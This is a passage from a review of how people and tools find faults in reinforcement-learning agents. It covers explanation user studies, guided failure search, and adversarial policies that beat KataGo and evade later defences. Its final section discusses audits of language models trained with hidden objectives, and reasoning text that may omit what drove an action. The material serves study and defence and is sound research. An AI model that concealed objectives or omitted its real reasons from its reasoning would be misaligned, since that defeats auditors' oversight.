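| Picked the faulty agent | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Picked the normal agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Could not tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Named the fault | 0 | 18 | 0 | 5 |

After the explanations, 27 people in one group and 14 in the other picked the faulty agent. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one experiment in a thousand.

The faulty agent's ship never moved in the generated pictures, which was a clear clue to the fault. The agent does not see the ship, so its choices cannot depend on it, and the pictures could change the agent's choice without moving the ship. Real frames differ from the original in many ways at once. Some had an extra alien on the far side of the screen, and others came from a new round of the game. In at least one frame the ship had also moved, which hid the clue.

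### Explanations that lower accuracy

The generated pictures were blurry in places and sometimes lost small objects such as bullets, but the real frames were still the worse explanation. Olson and colleagues conclude that giving people no explanation is better than giving them a bad one.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. Correct answers fell from 19 to 14, but the number of people who accused the normal agent stayed at nine, and the number who could not tell rose by five. The real frames seem to have made people less certain without making them wrong more often. The fall in correct answers was also not statistically significant (p = 0.14), so it may be due to chance.

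The paper is inconsistent about whether participants who saw real frames got better at picking the faulty agent. According to one passage, both groups improved significantly, with p = 0.0009 for the group that saw real frames. That passage is probably a mistake, because the paper's table and later discussion both indicate that this group got worse. The chi-square tests comparing answers before and after are also questionable, because they treat the two sets of answers as if they came from different people. The comparison between the two groups does not have this problem.

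### How the task differed from a real inspection

The participants knew that exactly one of the two agents was faulty, whereas an engineer inspecting a new policy usually has only one agent, which may have no fault. In a standard model of such judgements, the viewer gets a noisy impression of how faulty each agent is and picks the one that seems worse. Under this model, someone who picks correctly from 90% of pairs would judge only about 82% of single agents correctly.

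False alarms matter most when faults are uncommon. Suppose one in 20 agents is faulty, and an engineer judges 1,000 agents with 82% accuracy on both faulty and healthy ones. The engineer would reject 41 of the 50 faulty agents but also 171 of the 950 healthy ones, so about four out of five rejections would be false alarms.

The researchers also used their knowledge of the fault when they prepared the explanations. The generator has a setting that controls how much the picture changes when the agent's choice changes. The researchers set it to 50 for most agents but 100 for the faulty one, to make the changes easy to see. Someone who doesn't know which agent is faulty couldn't do this. That person could use 100 for every agent, but high values can distort the pictures, and the researchers did not test how people would do with the same setting for both agents.

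Some of the improvement may have come from the chart, which gave participants a count of their own observations that they had not had after the videos. Several participants wrote that the chart had influenced their final answer. Both groups saw a chart, so it cannot explain the difference between the groups.

The fault may have suited the method. If participants had guessed both answers at random, seven or eight of the 60 would have named the ship after the videos, but none did. Perhaps they assumed that a player knows where its own ship is, and the pictures corrected them. The pictures might add less for a fault that people already suspect. The researchers had also intended the fault to be invisible without explanations, but after the videos alone, 36 people picked the faulty agent and 19 picked the normal one.

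### Testing a suspicion with chosen clips

Olson and colleagues chose the game positions for their participants. Amitai and colleagues tested whether people do better when they can choose what to look at. They compared ASQ-IT, which lets viewers ask for clips with certain features, to a list of 40 clips that the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm had selected and ranked by importance.

The experimenters built each faulty agent from two ordinary ones. The first drove the simulated car until a trigger event, such as being in lane 2 and below another car on the screen, and then the second took over. In one faulty agent, the second preferred the top lane, and in the other, it tried to hit other cars. This design resembles a fault that appears only in certain conditions, which is harder to find than one that affects every decision.

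The 13 participants had each taken at least one course in artificial intelligence or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT and five used HIGHLIGHTS. The first task was to pick the trigger for the top-lane agent from four options. All eight ASQ-IT users asked for clips of the possible triggers, and six recognised the right one as soon as they saw its clips. The HIGHLIGHTS users had to go through their clips without knowing whether any of the four events would appear, and they mostly chose the trigger they had seen most often.

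The task for the second agent was harder because participants had no list of answers to choose from. The researchers showed them two clips of the car trying to collide, told them what the fault was and asked what had triggered it. Participants then checked their guesses with their tool. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users changed their guess, and four of those six improved it. Only one HIGHLIGHTS user changed hers, and her new answer was worse.

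Five ASQ-IT users thought of the exact trigger at some point, and four of them confirmed and submitted it. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users also thought of it but dropped it for a more general answer that was only partly right. They had no way to call up the clips that would have supported the correct explanation.

The study had too few participants to prove much. Four of the eight ASQ-IT users ended with the exact answer, compared with at most two of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. Even if none of the five had succeeded, a gap that large would arise by chance in about one experiment in ten. One of the researchers also sat with every participant and encouraged them to think aloud, which may have made them more careful. The triggers consisted of conditions that participants could select from ASQ-IT's menus. The tool would lose much of its advantage if, for example, a car misbehaved only on wet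 roads and the menus had no entry for them.

The descriptions of how people worked are more informative than the scores. Viewers who can ask for a particular situation can test a suspicion without waiting for that situation to appear in a fixed set of clips.

### Agents that differ on purpose

Sequeira and Gervasio gave their participants no hint that anything was wrong. The three agents they trained to play Frogger differed by design:

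- The first agent saw cars at a moderate distance. It reached level 4.6 on average.
- The second saw cars from much further away, which made it too cautious. It reached level 2.0 and ran out of moves 3,027 times in 2,000 games.
- The third lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, when the others lost 200. Reaching the far bank earned only 5,000, so it never tried to cross. It waited near the river until a car hit it or it ran out of moves, and never got past level 1.

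The third agent is a good example of the effect of a faulty reward, since it responded reasonably to the penalty its designers had chosen.

The researchers recruited 82 people and excluded five who failed a quiz on the rules or rushed through the survey. Each of the other 77 saw six of eleven kinds of summary, with clips of all three agents side by side. The instructions called the agents "players" so that people would think they were watching humans. Participants said where each player needed more practice, and could answer that it needed none. This task is closer to a real inspection than choosing between two agents is.

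No kind of summary made the third agent's problem clear. People thought it needed practice everywhere, although it could cross the road and failed only at the river.

The scoring makes it hard to tell how many participants got this right. Sequeira and Gervasio compared the answers about practice with where each agent died. The third agent never entered the river and so never died there, which means a participant who correctly answered "river" would have counted as wrong. The scores for the agent's overall ability have a different flaw. The error measure compares the spread of people's answers with the spread of the agent's results. The agent reached the same level and lost all three lives in every game, so its results had no spread, and the error was close to its maximum for every kind of summary, regardless of people's average answer.

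The study does give evidence about false alarms, since clips that showed only difficult or uncertain moments made the best agent look weak. An engineer who looks only at such moments may find more real faults, but will also tend to reject good policies.

Other experiments used agents that differed in skill. Sequeira and Gervasio describe a 2018 study by Huang and colleagues, who trained two policies for the game Pong, one for much longer than the other. Participants saw critical states, in which one action is worth much more than the rest. They then said whether they trusted each policy and whether they would take over from it in particular situations. Seeing the critical states led to an appropriate level of trust, but someone can notice that a policy plays badly without knowing what is wrong with it.

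Admoni and colleagues also used agents designed to differ. One went efficiently to its goal, one could see only nearby squares, and one acted at random. Participants matched summaries to videos better than chance, whether the summaries were text or HIGHLIGHTS clips. Text had no significant advantage over the clips, and which format did better varied by agent.

With about 96 participants in each group, this null result is more informative than one from 13 people. The study would probably have detected a very large advantage for either format, but it could easily have missed a modest one. It also tested whether participants recognised an agent's usual behaviour, so someone could match the efficient agent to its summary perfectly without learning about the agent's occasional failures.

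The same limit applies to studies in which people predict actions. In *RACCER* (2023), participants saw counterfactual explanations for ten situations and then, without explanations, predicted what the agent would do in ten others. They were right 76% of the time. A person could predict all ten correctly and still not know about a fault that appears in one situation in a thousand. Prediction can also be a poor test of understanding when an agent succeeds in ways that people find strange. Olson and colleagues rejected it for this reason, citing an earlier experiment in which people with explanations sometimes predicted worse than random guessing.

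A difference between agents is not always a fault, either. The Pac-Man agents in *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) had learned different strategies. One averaged 2,036 points and another 1,488, although both survived for about 700 steps. The lower score is a fault only if the owner wanted the agent to score points.

### Repairing the agent

After finding a fault, an engineer still has to fix it. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *Interactive Explanations*, let 13 people with no expertise in reinforcement learning repair a bot that had learned to play a copy of Super Mario Bros. on the game's first level. The researchers designed a new level to defeat the bot in three places. In the first, it ran into an enemy when there were coins overhead; in the second, it tried to jump on an enemy, hit a platform above and died; and in the third, it jumped in circles forever near a trapped enemy.

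Participants could pause the game and ask why the bot had chosen an action, or why not a different one. Each answer used a fixed template that gave the bot's short-term goal, its estimate of the danger, and the features of the situation that mattered most. Participants repaired the bot by editing the same template, replacing the action and goal with better ones. The bot then practised in a small test area for 5 to 30 seconds and applied what it had learned to all similar situations.

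For the first bug, the template's explanation was that the bot ran right because doing so was "certain" to be safe and made progress. This accurately reported the bot's estimate, but the estimate was wrong. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi believe that the bug came from the bot's faulty model of the game. Someone who has just watched Mario die can see from this explanation where the error lies, but the same words may reassure someone who reads them before anything has gone wrong.

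Twelve of the 13 participants got the bot through the level, and the other failed only at the third bug. Participants spent about 25 minutes on average on the three repairs. For comparison, the researchers tried to fix the bugs by changing the rewards and training eight new bots, which took between three and seven hours each. Six of them solved every bug except the first, and two solved none.

The experiment shows that people without training in the field can repair an agent with this tool, but not that the explanations helped them, because it had no control group that could edit the bot's behaviour without seeing explanations. Finding the bugs took no skill, since the bot died or got stuck at each one. Most participants preferred to ask only why the bot had not taken some other action, which suggests that they often had a repair in mind before they asked. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning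 Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), a study of how well people recognise agents' preferences, included a control group that saw a summary of each agent but no explanations of individual decisions.

The bot was also much simpler than most of the agents in this literature. It used a short list of features, such as the distance to the nearest enemy, and a table of what usually happens next. A repair could change the bot's action in exactly the situations that matched the template, whereas training a neural network on a few situations can change its action in many others. Even so, only eight of the 13 participants made every change they wanted, including changes to the bot's style of play.

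A repair is easier to score than a description of the fault, because the experimenter can run the repaired agent instead of judging whether a participant's description is close enough. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose scoring explanation methods this way, with a language model making the repairs. Their design includes a control in which the model gets no explanation. They have published the plan but no results.

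### A fixed procedure for reviewing behaviour

Researchers can change how people use an explanation instead of improving the explanation itself. The US Army developed the after-action review, a discussion for learning from exercises. As *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) defines it, participants work out what was supposed to happen, what happened, why it happened, and how to keep the strengths and correct the weaknesses.

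AAR/AI is a version of the after-action review for assessing AI systems. A tester assessing a robot with distance sensors might first write down that the robot should slow down before a narrow gap. The tester then watches the clip, records that the robot kept its speed, and checks the explanation for a reason. Without writing this down first, the tester might see nothing odd when the robot passes through the gap. Rachum and colleagues describe the procedure as an attempt to falsify a belief about the agent.

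*How Far Are We?* (2023), a study in which students used AAR/AI to assess ChatGPT's faults, reports that an earlier experiment supports the procedure. In that experiment, people who followed the procedure found significantly more faults and had greater precision, meaning that a larger share of the faults they reported were real. The greater precision matters because people can also find more faults by reporting everything that looks slightly strange, but this usually lowers their precision.

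The choice of tool does not always matter in a review of this kind. In the study of human-robot teams, the researchers compared three versions of a shortened review. Every team performed better afterwards, with no statistically significant difference between the versions. The researchers measured team performance, not whether the teams found faults, and the teams may have improved partly through practice.

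Newer tools combine after-action review with a language model. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes one for people who build a house with an AI agent in a game. The tool replays the mission from both points of view and lets the person ask questions. In the paper's example, someone notices in the video that the agent keeps chopping wood although there is already enough for the whole house, and asks what stage of its plan the agent had reached. The person finds the fault by watching the replay, and the explanation helps only in finding its cause.

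### Results, confidence and repetition

| Study | People | Planted fault or difference | What people used | Result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | 60 | Agent cannot see its own ship | Generated pictures or real frames | 27 of 30 against 14 of 30 picked the faulty agent; 18 against 5 named the fault | 2 of 30 against 9 of 30 accused the normal agent |
| Amitai and colleagues | 13 | Behaviour changes after a trigger | ASQ-IT or HIGHLIGHTS | 4 of 8 against at most 2 of 5 gave the exact trigger | Not measured, since both test agents were faulty |
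| Sequeira and Gervasio | 77 | Badly adjusted vision; excessive penalty for water | Eleven kinds of clip summary | No summary gave an accurate impression of all three agents | Clips of difficult moments made the best agent look weak |
| Admoni and colleagues | 192 | Short sight; random actions | Text or HIGHLIGHTS clips | No significant difference in recognising agents | Not measured |
| Arzate Cruz and Igarashi | 13 | Three bugs in a game level | Editable explanations, with no comparison group | 12 of 13 got the bot through the level | Not measured |

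Only Olson and colleagues counted both how many people identified the faulty agent and how many could name the fault. Of the 27 people who identified the agent after seeing generated pictures, nine could not name what was wrong with it. Identifying the faulty agent may be enough for an operator who only has to decide whether to install it, but an engineer who has to repair it also needs to know what the fault is.

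People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. All 60 of Olson and colleagues' participants said the explanations were useful, including the 30 who saw real frames and became less accurate as a group. Only one of the 60 said the videos were useful, although more than half had picked the right agent from the videos alone. Most of Admoni and colleagues' participants preferred the text, although it gave them no significant advantage.

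People's confidence was sometimes better justified when they could check their ideas. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users changed their confidence for a good reason. Two became more confident after confirming the right trigger, and four became less confident after finding their guess was wrong or incomplete. But one user with a partly correct answer looked for clips that supported it and became more confident. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users lost confidence because they could not find the clips they needed.

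None of these studies repeats another's agents, faults and method, so the most striking result, the rise from 17 to 27 correct answers, has been shown for only one fault in one game. Separate experiments by Amir and Amir and by Huang and colleagues give some support to a broader finding, that showing people the moments where the choice of action matters most helps them judge how good an agent is. In both, the weaker agents had simply had less training, so neither experiment tested whether such moments reveal a specific fault.

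People also did better when they could question the agent. Rachum and colleagues cite a 2024 study of ASQ-IT in which questioning the agent made people better at identifying faulty behaviour, though it comes from the same group as the first study. They also cite LangXRL, a 2022 system that lets people edit the agent's recent history and see how its behaviour changes. LangXRL's users improved more at spotting abnormal behaviour than people who received a fixed text.

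Rachum and colleagues say that none of the earlier studies they list directly compares explanation methods on a controlled set of malfunctions. That is slightly too strong, since Amitai and colleagues compared two tools on the same two faulty agents, but their experiment had 13 participants and could not establish which tool better helps people find faults.

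## Do explanations find unplanted faults, and does direct search find more?

A few researchers have inspected agents that nobody had sabotaged and reported faults in them. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers confirmed the faults and whether ordinary testing would have revealed them anyway.

### Impossible predictions in a strategy game

Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, inspected an agent that plays Tug of War, a two-player game their laboratory designed. The map has a top lane and a bottom lane, and each player has a base in both. Every 30 seconds the players buy buildings, which produce soldiers that march along the lane and attack. A player wins by destroying either of the opponent's bases.

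The agent has learned to predict what the game will look like 30 seconds later and to estimate its chance of winning from there. To choose an action, it combines 20 of its own actions with 10 of its opponent's, then follows each combination with five more of its own and three more of its opponent's. This gives 3,000 possible futures. The explanation is this tree of futures, which people can open branch by branch on a screen. It is faithful because the agent uses the same tree to choose its action, but it is too large for anyone to read in full.

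Five people who had developed the software or designed the agent searched the trees together for about four hours. They started from 13 games that the agent had lost. They looked mainly at moments just before its estimated chance of winning fell sharply, and at moments when the estimates varied widely between actions. They reported these flaws:

- The agent predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which never happens in this game.
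- It predicted different numbers of soldiers in the bottom lane after two pairs of actions, although both pairs affected only the top lane.
- It expected the opponent to have two soldiers of a type that none of the opponent's buildings could produce.
- It predicted the loss of its own base, which ends the game, but kept planning and gave itself some chance of winning.
- It considered two nearly identical sequences of actions with nearly identical results, and expected to win by destroying the top base in one and the bottom base in the other.

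The first four are confirmed flaws because each prediction is impossible under the rules of the game. The fifth is only suspicious, because a small change can decide a close game.

The group then wrote a script to search every tree from six lost games for the first flaw. In four of the games, the agent had expected a base to regain health shortly before it lost. This doesn't show that the flaw caused the losses, because the script searched only lost games, and a base is usually badly damaged just before a loss. Lam and colleagues suspect that the agent had seen too few such positions, because it usually won late in training, but they do not report retraining it.

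Counting wins and losses would not have revealed any of these flaws, but the script would have, without a person having to look at a tree. Anyone could have written the script beforehand, but apparently nobody thought of the rule until they saw the agent break it.

### Failures and false sightings in CoinRun

*Understanding RL Vision* examines an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which it must pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers built an interface that finds groups of neurons that respond to the same kind of object, such as a coin or a buzzsaw, and marks where in the image each group raised or lowered the agent's estimate of its chance of success.

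The agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers used the interface to find the cause of three failures. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent has no memory of earlier images, so it drifted towards the buzzsaw and could not turn back when the saw reappeared. In another, the platform where the agent meant to land moved out of view. In the third, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy.

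Ordinary testing had already found these three failures, and the interface only helped to explain them. The researchers picked the examples by hand. They do not report replaying the levels with changes such as removing the enemy, so their explanations are plausible but unconfirmed.

They also found two single-step errors that a test of the agent's behaviour would have missed, because neither changed what the agent did. In one, a yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, looked enough like a coin to raise the agent's estimate of success from 95% to 98%. In the other, the agent mistook its own crouching figure for a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. They found both by searching for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the agent expected.

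To check that the interface had identified the right neurons, the researchers edited the network to stop it detecting buzzsaws and ran it on 10,000 levels. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. This result is much stronger evidence than a convincing picture. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the unedited agent failed because of them in 32.2% of levels. The edited agent must therefore still have detected many buzzsaws in a way the interface had not shown.

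The interface was least useful for the agents with the most serious fault. Agents trained on only 100 levels completed nearly all of those levels but only about 63% of new ones. Two researchers judged whether each neuron group made sense. On average, they accepted 20% of the groups for these agents and 84% for agents trained on 100,000 levels, which completed 99% of new levels. The ratings were subjective, and the unreadable groups were a hint that the agents trained on 100 levels had memorised them. But testing those agents on a few dozen new levels would have exposed the problem more quickly and clearly.

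The interface also showed that the agent used coins to estimate its success. This reasonably suggests that it was looking for the coin, but nobody could tell from the interface whether it would ignore a coin placed elsewhere, because the coin was at the end of every training level. When Langosco and colleagues later moved the coin, their CoinRun agents ran past it. They used different agents and a slightly different version of the game, so the agent in *Understanding RL Vision* may not have had this fault.

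### A Pong player that follows its opponent

In the Atari version of Pong, the computer opponent always follows the ball with its paddle, so an agent can position its paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary deep reinforcement learning agents learn to do this. The agents scored well, and maps of the important parts of the image suggested sensible reasons for their actions. When the researchers hid the opponent, the agents could not catch the ball.

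Delfosse and colleagues credit the discovery to a more readable kind of policy that they call a SCoBot. It starts from a list of the objects on the screen, computes relations between them, such as distances and speeds, and chooses an action with a decision tree. A reader can see whether the tree uses the distance to the ball or to the other paddle. If the tree uses the wrong one, an expert can delete that relation and retrain the policy. This corrected the fault in Pong.

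The researchers tested their agents on two altered versions of the game. In one, the opponent is invisible but keeps playing. In the other, it stops moving after returning the ball. An agent might fail in the first version only because it has never seen a screen without a visible opponent. The second version is a useful check on this, because a paddle that stands still looks normal in any single image.

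Ordinary games would never have exposed this fault, because the opponent always follows the ball in them. A single game with the opponent hidden exposes it, but someone has to think of hiding the opponent. The importance maps gave no reason to try this, but a decision tree that includes the opponent's paddle does.

### What a series of successful tests rules out

Suppose a policy fails in a share p of all runs. The chance that n independent tests all succeed is

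(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

This falls to 5% when pn reaches about 3, since e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. So after n tests without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing at that confidence that the rate is below one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure, or about 95 years at one test per second.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* gives the example of a company for which one accident caused by its self-driving car would outweigh the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should sell the car only if the car causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. By the formula, the car would have to drive 300 million miles without causing an accident for the company to be 95% confident that the rate is that low, and the result would not automatically apply to a retrained policy.

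The limit of 3/n applies only to conditions like those in the tests.

### Searching where weaker agents failed

If failures are rare, a tester can save most of the work by trying the situations most likely to cause one. The difficulty is knowing which those are before the agent has failed. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* solves this by learning from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often:

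1. During training, record the starting conditions of each run and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a second network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training.
3. To test the finished agent, generate many starting conditions, and run the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk.
4. Repeat step 3 until the agent fails.

The researchers tried this on cars in a racing simulator, where hitting a wall counted as a failure, and on simulated humanoids, where falling did. They trained five agents for each task. These are the results for the median agent:

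| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs until the first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs until the first failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, guided search, including training the predictor | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

The humanoid took about 300,000 runs to learn to stand. Random testing would have needed more runs than that for a 95% chance of finding at least one fall.

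A guided search concentrates on difficult cases, so the tester has to correct for this when estimating the agent's real failure rate. Suppose 1% of all tracks have a sharp bend, and the search chooses such tracks half the time. They are then 50 times too common in the tests, so each failure on one of them should count as only 1/50 of a failure. If 500 runs with a sharp bend produce 10 failures and 500 other runs produce none, the estimated rate is (10/50)/1,000, or one in 5,000. A thousand random runs would probably have produced no failures.

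With this correction, estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability took 750 driving runs, compared with 11,000 random runs. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 runs, compared with 510,000 random ones. The researchers also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it gave no basis for choosing the most reliable of those 36. The version chosen by guided testing was over three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

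The method assumes that the finished agent fails in the same kinds of situation as its predecessors. If it has a new fault, the predictor may steer the search away from it. The search also considers only starting conditions that could occur in training, so it would not move CoinRun's coin or hide the opponent in Pong.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

An opponent can create situations that neither player would reach in an ordinary game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such opponents, called adversaries, against KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, but each adversary played a copy of KataGo that did not learn, and trained only on its own moves. When looking ahead, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, but it had no access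 to the network's coefficients.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule that prevented such passes and trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to surround a group of stones with a large ring, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

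KataGo gets stronger when it examines more positions before each move, and at 4,096 positions it is already much stronger than the best human players. The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at that setting. It also won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

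Many players had used KataGo since 2019 to practise and analyse games, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness. An explanation based on KataGo's own estimates would not have helped, because those estimates showed that KataGo was nearly certain to win.

After the search found the attack, a Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program, without help from a computer. The researchers also compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. A few groups of neurons in one late layer reacted very differently to the two positions. This may help explain the weakness, but the researchers could make the comparison only because they already knew from the search that rings were the problem.

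### Defences and new attacks

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with such a ring. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a newer network that examined only 32 positions per move. After further training, the adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games against the same network, which now examined 4,096 positions per move.

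In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against later versions of KataGo. They also tried a stronger defence of their own, in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving for nine rounds.

| Defence | New attack | Positions examined by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on known positions, December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
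| Practice on known positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on known positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, found by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The attacker in the last row used less than 5% of the computation used for the defender. Each defender learned to beat the attacks it had practised against, but a new variation that looks almost the same to a human player could still defeat it. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer. The new program reached professional strength but also lost to ring attacks, so the original type of network was not the cause. They suspect self-play training is the cause, because a program that only plays itself may never learn to judge such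 positions.

The defences had some effect, since attackers won less often against defenders that searched deeply. But an engineer who tested the defended programs only against the known adversary would have concluded that the problem was solved. Failing to find an attack is therefore weak evidence of safety if a different search might find one.

A successful search doesn't show how often the fault matters either. Almost nobody plays like these adversaries by accident, so KataGo's owner might never lose a game this way. The owner of a security system or a trading program has more reason to worry, because other people can profit from finding its weaknesses.

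### Changing situations and decisions automatically

Training an adversary takes a lot of computation. Software testers often use a method that takes less, called fuzzing, in which a program repeatedly alters an input and checks for a crash or other unusual behaviour. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a related method for policies that play with or against others. MADRID keeps a collection of different situations and tries to make each one harder for the policy, an approach called quality-diversity search. It requires no training and no knowledge of how the policy works. The thesis contrasts this with the attack on KataGo, which used reinforcement learning and computationally intensive tree search.

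A tester can also alter the policy's decisions instead of its situation. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) adapted a method programmers use to find the line of code responsible for a bug. They ran a policy many times and replaced its action in randomly chosen states with a default, such as repeating the previous action. They compared how often the runs succeeded with and without the replacement.

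If 80% of runs succeed with the policy's own action in a state and 30% succeed with the default, the decision in that state is important. If both figures are 60%, it doesn't matter. If they are 50% and 75%, the policy does worse than a trivial rule, which suggests a fault. Pouget and colleagues used their ranking only to find important decisions and reported no faults. In Pong, a policy kept 90% of its performance when it made its own decision in only the 21% of states ranked most important and used the default in the rest.

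One of their results suggests that a summary of a policy's most important decisions could make a poor policy look much like a good one, so anyone who looks for faults only among those decisions could miss them. They compared a good policy with a poor one in CartPole, the pole-balancing task. The two policies chose the same action in 80% of the top tenth of states ranked by importance, and most of their differences lay further down the ranking. This was a preliminary experiment on one simple task.

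LEGIBLE, a 2025 system by Tappler and colleagues, mines rules from a policy's behaviour and uses them both to find weak decisions and to correct them. Rachum and colleagues report that it raised the total reward by up to 273% in a highway driving task without retraining the policy. Large percentage gains are easier to achieve when the original policy is poor, but a gain in reward confirms that the decisions were weak, which a plausible explanation alone would not.

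### Scoring explanations by the repairs they lead to

Lam and colleagues did not test a second group for the same four hours without the trees, so nobody knows how many flaws it would have found. EvalXRL, a benchmark planned by Rachum and colleagues, would make this comparison by having a language model repair deliberately broken agents. In some runs, the model would also have an explanation method, such as saliency maps or a decision tree extracted from the policy, which it could use repeatedly within a budget.

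The planned tasks include collecting treasure on a small grid, cooling a data centre and controlling traffic lights. In one version of the treasure task, the discount factor is 0.3 instead of 0.99. A treasure worth 10 that is six steps away then counts for only 10 × 0.3^6 ≈ 0.007, while a treasure worth 1 that is one step away counts for 0.3. The agent therefore prefers small treasures nearby. In one version of the cooling task, a sensor reads 5 °C too high. In another, the code is correct, but the agent trained on summer weather and has to work in winter.

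The score measures how much of the lost performance the repair restores:

score = (repaired − broken) / (healthy − broken)

Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1. If the healthy agent earns 100 points, the broken one 40 and the repaired one 85, the repair recovers 45 of the 60 lost points, so the score is 0.75. If the model reaches 0.50 without an explanation, the explanation method gets credit only for the difference of 0.25. In some comparison runs, the model is told what is wrong. If it still can't restore full performance, the remaining difficulty is in making the repair, not finding the fault.

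Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one explanation method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. To detect this, they also plan to report scores without the lower limit of 0, because with that limit a repair that makes the agent worse would score the same as one that changes nothing.

The design has some weaknesses, most of which Rachum and colleagues discuss. The faults are planted and chosen by hand. The model can read the source code, so it might notice a discount factor of 0.3 without any explanation, and it may have seen similar bugs in its training data. A language model also reads numbers and text more easily than pictures, so a method that helps it may not help a person. The score also depends on how well each method's instructions are written.

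### Simple baselines in audits of language models

Researchers who audit language models already use this kind of comparison. They train a model to have a hidden objective or another concealed flaw, then see whether investigators can uncover it. Rachum and colleagues cite two such studies from 2026. AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that tools that do well when tested on their own often fail to help an AI investigator that must decide how to use them. Pando, by Zhong and colleagues, compared methods that look inside a model with asking the model questions on the same budget, and found that most of the methods that look inside did no better.

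These results show why a study needs a comparison group, but they don't establish that explanations of other policies are useless. The flaws were planted here too, and a language model, unlike a robot's controller, can answer questions.

Developers use reinforcement learning to train many language-model agents to reason in text before they act. Reading that text is one of the simplest ways to explain what an agent does next, and it needs no extra tool, but the text may leave out what determined the action. Rachum and colleagues suggest extending their benchmark to language models, and they list reading this reasoning among the simple methods that more elaborate tools would have to beat.
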